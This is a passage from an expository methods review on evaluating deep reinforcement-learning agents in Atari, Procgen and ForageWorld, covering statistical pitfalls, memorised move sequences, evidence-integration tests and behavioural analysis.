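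If changing one factor moves some games from the high-scoring cluster to the low-scoring one, the mean score falls moderately even though no single game became moderately worse. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores.

They also warn against choosing the agent with the best score, because that score is partly luck. In Breakout, the reported standard error for PPO implies that single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 100 points, if the error was calculated from all 1,000 games. With that spread, if ten equally good agents each play 30 games, the best average will be about 28 points too high. An experimenter who picks that agent and uses the same 30 games as the baseline would see its score drop by about 28 points even after a harmless change. Running a fresh set of baseline games after choosing the agent prevents this.

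An experimenter who trains only a few agents can also miss a rare failure. Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm to check their versions of the Atari games. One agent trained with ACKTR, another actor-critic method, averaged less than 2 points in Breakout. If one run in ten fails like this, an experimenter who trains three agents has a 73% chance of missing it.

To estimate how a change affects agents trained with a given method, the experimenter should calculate the effect separately for each agent and treat those effects as the data. Blüml and colleagues used three trained agents per method. With three agents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average effect extends about 2.5 standard deviations of the individual effects to each side, compared with about 0.7 for ten agents.

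Testing one agent is enough for some purposes. Tosch and colleagues varied the ball's launch angle for a single PPO agent, and they describe such tests as a way to check one agent before use or to prove that a behaviour can occur. Their result proves that PPO can produce a player that copes with unfamiliar angles, but not that PPO usually does.

### When the agent's play doesn't change

If altering an object has no effect on an agent's play, the agent may have learned to ignore that object, or it may hardly be using the picture. An agent can win a game that always starts and unfolds in the same way with a fixed sequence of moves. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) found agents that appeared to play this way. Their Freeway agent always pressed "up", and their Bowling agent played an opening sequence followed by a repeating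 loop.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for such sequences in seven Atari games with no randomness. They turned each agent into a finite-state machine by compressing its recurrent network's memory and image features into short codes. The machine is a list of states, with an action for each and rules for moving between them. Wherever the next state depended on the image, they removed the alternative transitions one by one and kept each removal that didn't hurt the score.

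In all seven games, the researchers could remove every important-looking choice, leaving a fixed series of moves that still scored 21 in Pong, 404 in Breakout and 1,820 in Space Invaders. In one version of the Pong agent, the only such choice came at the start of each point and depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even points. Removing it had no effect. By contrast, a spacecraft-landing task with random variation still had 184 or 230 of these choices left, depending on the size of the codes.

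These results show that the agents didn't need the picture to get their scores, but not that the original networks ignored it. An agent that follows the ball would also make the same moves every time if the ball always took the same path. The researchers built the machines from ordinary play, so the machines don't show what the network does when someone moves the ball.

In *Human-level but not human-like: Deep Reinforcement Learning in the dark*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues removed the picture during training instead. In a game that never changed, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from the player's location alone than from images. Location is enough because the right move from each place is always the same, and the network doesn't have to learn to process an image. People also solved a version that showed only the player much faster than one whose pictures prevented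 them from using their usual visual knowledge. Neither result shows that an agent trained on full images ignores them.

When a distractor has no effect on an agent's play, an experimenter can check what that result means by also testing a change that ought to matter, such as blanking the screen. If the agent plays just as well with a blank screen, the distractor result means very little. If the blank screen ruins its play, the agent has probably learned to ignore the distractor. The experimenter should also report how large an effect the data could have missed. With 200 rollouts per condition and a success rate of 90%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant effect" is compatible with a loss of 5 points.

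Random starting positions and randomly repeated actions make memorisation harder but may not eliminate it. When Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with randomness, it produced large numbers of states that differed from one episode to the next. They suggest that the agents may have stored many short sequences and picked the one that best matched the current picture, although the method may simply have worked poorly on these games.

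### One curve, several mechanisms

Two agents can have much the same psychometric function but arrive at their answers in different ways, as the dot-motion agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained with and without a recurrent layer seem to have done. If $m_i$ is the motion signal at step $i$, with positive values for rightward motion, an observer that adds up evidence answers when

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\Big| \ge B,$$

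while an extrema detector answers when a single $|m_i|$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ and forgets everything smaller.

Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated integrators and extrema detectors and found that the usual tests can't tell them apart. An extrema detector wastes evidence, but it can match an integrator's accuracy if its samples are less noisy, and the experimenter usually doesn't know how noisy they are. Its accuracy also improves with longer viewing, because it is less likely to end without a clear sample and have to guess. When viewing time is fixed and the experimenter only averages the choices, a short burst of motion is less informative too, because it affects the choices of both observers about equally whether it comes early or late.

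Their solution is to test the same observer in two tasks. In one, the observer chooses when to answer, and in the other, the experimenter decides how long the dots stay visible. The clarity of the individual samples should be the same in both tasks, so an estimate from one should predict accuracy in the other. Very easy trials show how much of the response time is unrelated to the decision. The extrema model could explain the response times of six people only if the samples were four to seven times as clear as the other model required. The extrema model failed at least one of the tests for every participant, and five of the six showed prolonged accumulation of evidence.

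This test is easier with a game-playing agent because there are no nerve or muscle delays to estimate. The agent can also complete enough trials to distinguish the models. In Stine and colleagues' simulations of the free-response task alone, 181 of 200 datasets did not strongly support either model with ten trials at each motion strength, but all but one strongly supported the correct model with 1,000. The agent would have to practise both tasks, though, or the difference between them would be another unfamiliar change.

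*Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler test for stimuli made of separate samples. If the samples are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −5, the total is 3, so an observer that uses the total should answer "right", while one that responds only to the sample largest in absolute value should answer "left". Such trials made up 2.6% and 5.5% of the data from two monkeys, whose choices usually followed the total. With simulated agents, every test trial could be of this kind. An agent that chooses when to answer may respond before the −5 arrives, so the experimenter would need to fix the viewing time or vary the order of the samples.

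### Is the object hard to see, or is the task hard to learn?

An agent may ignore an object because it can't pick the object out or because it never learned what to do about it. In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) separated these difficulties by training PPO agents on altered versions of the 16 Procgen games and testing them on new levels.

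To measure how hard a game is to see, researchers compared agents that received ordinary images with agents that received masks. Some masks only separated objects from the background, while others also gave each type of object its own label. The more the masks improved learning, the higher the game's perceptual score.

To measure how hard it is to learn from the rewards, they gave every agent the labelled masks and made the rewards less reliable. A reward $R$ arrived only with probability $p$, which was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, but was worth $R/p$ when it did. Its expected value is therefore still

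$$p \times \frac{R}{p} = R,$$

so the best policy doesn't change. What changes is the variance, $R^2(1-p)/p$, which rises from 0 to $3R^2$ when $p$ falls to 0.25. A game got a high score for learning difficulty if this changed the agents' results a lot.

By these measures, seven games were hard mainly because of what the agent had to see. One was Plunder, in which the player shoots ships that match a given picture. Bigfish and Leaper were hard mainly because of the rewards, Maze was hard in both ways, and the other six were relatively easy in both. These labels are relative because the researchers scaled the scores from the easiest to the hardest of the 16 games.

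They then checked the perceptual scores with a network pretrained to pick out moving objects. The network helped more in games with higher perceptual scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across seven games. To check learning difficulty, they gave extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as reaching the next lane in Leaper. The correlation was 0.92, but across only three games.

The perceptual score still combines several effects, because a labelled mask makes objects easier to find, removes the scenery and shows the agent which objects belong together. A high score could therefore mean that the objects are small, that the background is distracting, or that the agent has trouble recognising similar objects. Keeping the original background and only outlining each object would help to distinguish these explanations.

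Better vision and better learning also interacted. In 6 of the 16 games, switching to both labelled masks and PPG, a stronger algorithm, helped more than the sum of their separate benefits. The study took about 450 experiments and more than 10,000 GPU hours, so this kind of diagnosis requires far more computing than testing a frozen agent.

The same approach could explain why UNREAL stayed at chance in Psychlab's dot-motion task. An experimenter could retrain UNREAL with a direct signal for the direction of each dot. If it then learned the task, it had probably struggled to detect the motion. If it still failed, the problem would lie elsewhere, such as in combining the signals or learning which response earns the reward.

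### Watching what agents do freely

All these designs require the experimenter to know which factor to change. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue for studying agents more the way biologists study foraging animals, by recording complex behaviour and looking for patterns in it. Their game, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid in which the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half.

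The researchers trained PPO agents with a recurrent network, froze them and put them in new arenas. The agents first explored in widening loops, then went back fairly directly to places where they had found food. A regression on these choices showed that the agents favoured places they had visited recently and avoided those where they had met more predators. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point, but after about 20,000 updates they rather abruptly began to travel farther and make more tools. The reward curves showed this change only in part.

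A test of one chosen factor would probably have missed most of this. Free behaviour also avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, because every situation comes from the game. But many things vary together in free behaviour. Places that the agent visited recently also tend to be close by, so a preference for them may partly be a preference for short trips. The regression can account for such influences only if the researchers recorded them, and they couldn't record the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes that might serve as landmarks.

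The evidence for planning has a similar weakness. A linear readout of the network's internal activity could estimate the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memory and planning. But an agent's current position and habits reveal a lot about where it will be 50 steps later, even if it has no plan. The researchers had also trained these networks to report their current position, and without that training the readout no longer beat chance. A stricter test would check whether the internal activity predicts the future position better than the current position, direction and recent route do.

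Free behaviour can suggest which factor a controlled experiment should change. To test whether predators make an agent avoid a place, an experimenter could save the game before the agent reaches two equally distant food patches, then run two branches from that save, with a predator at a different patch in each. In both branches, the agent would have to take the same forced route past both patches, so that it sees the same places for the same length of time, and start its free choice with the same health. If it then tends to return to whichever patch had no predator, the encounter itself must have affected its choice.
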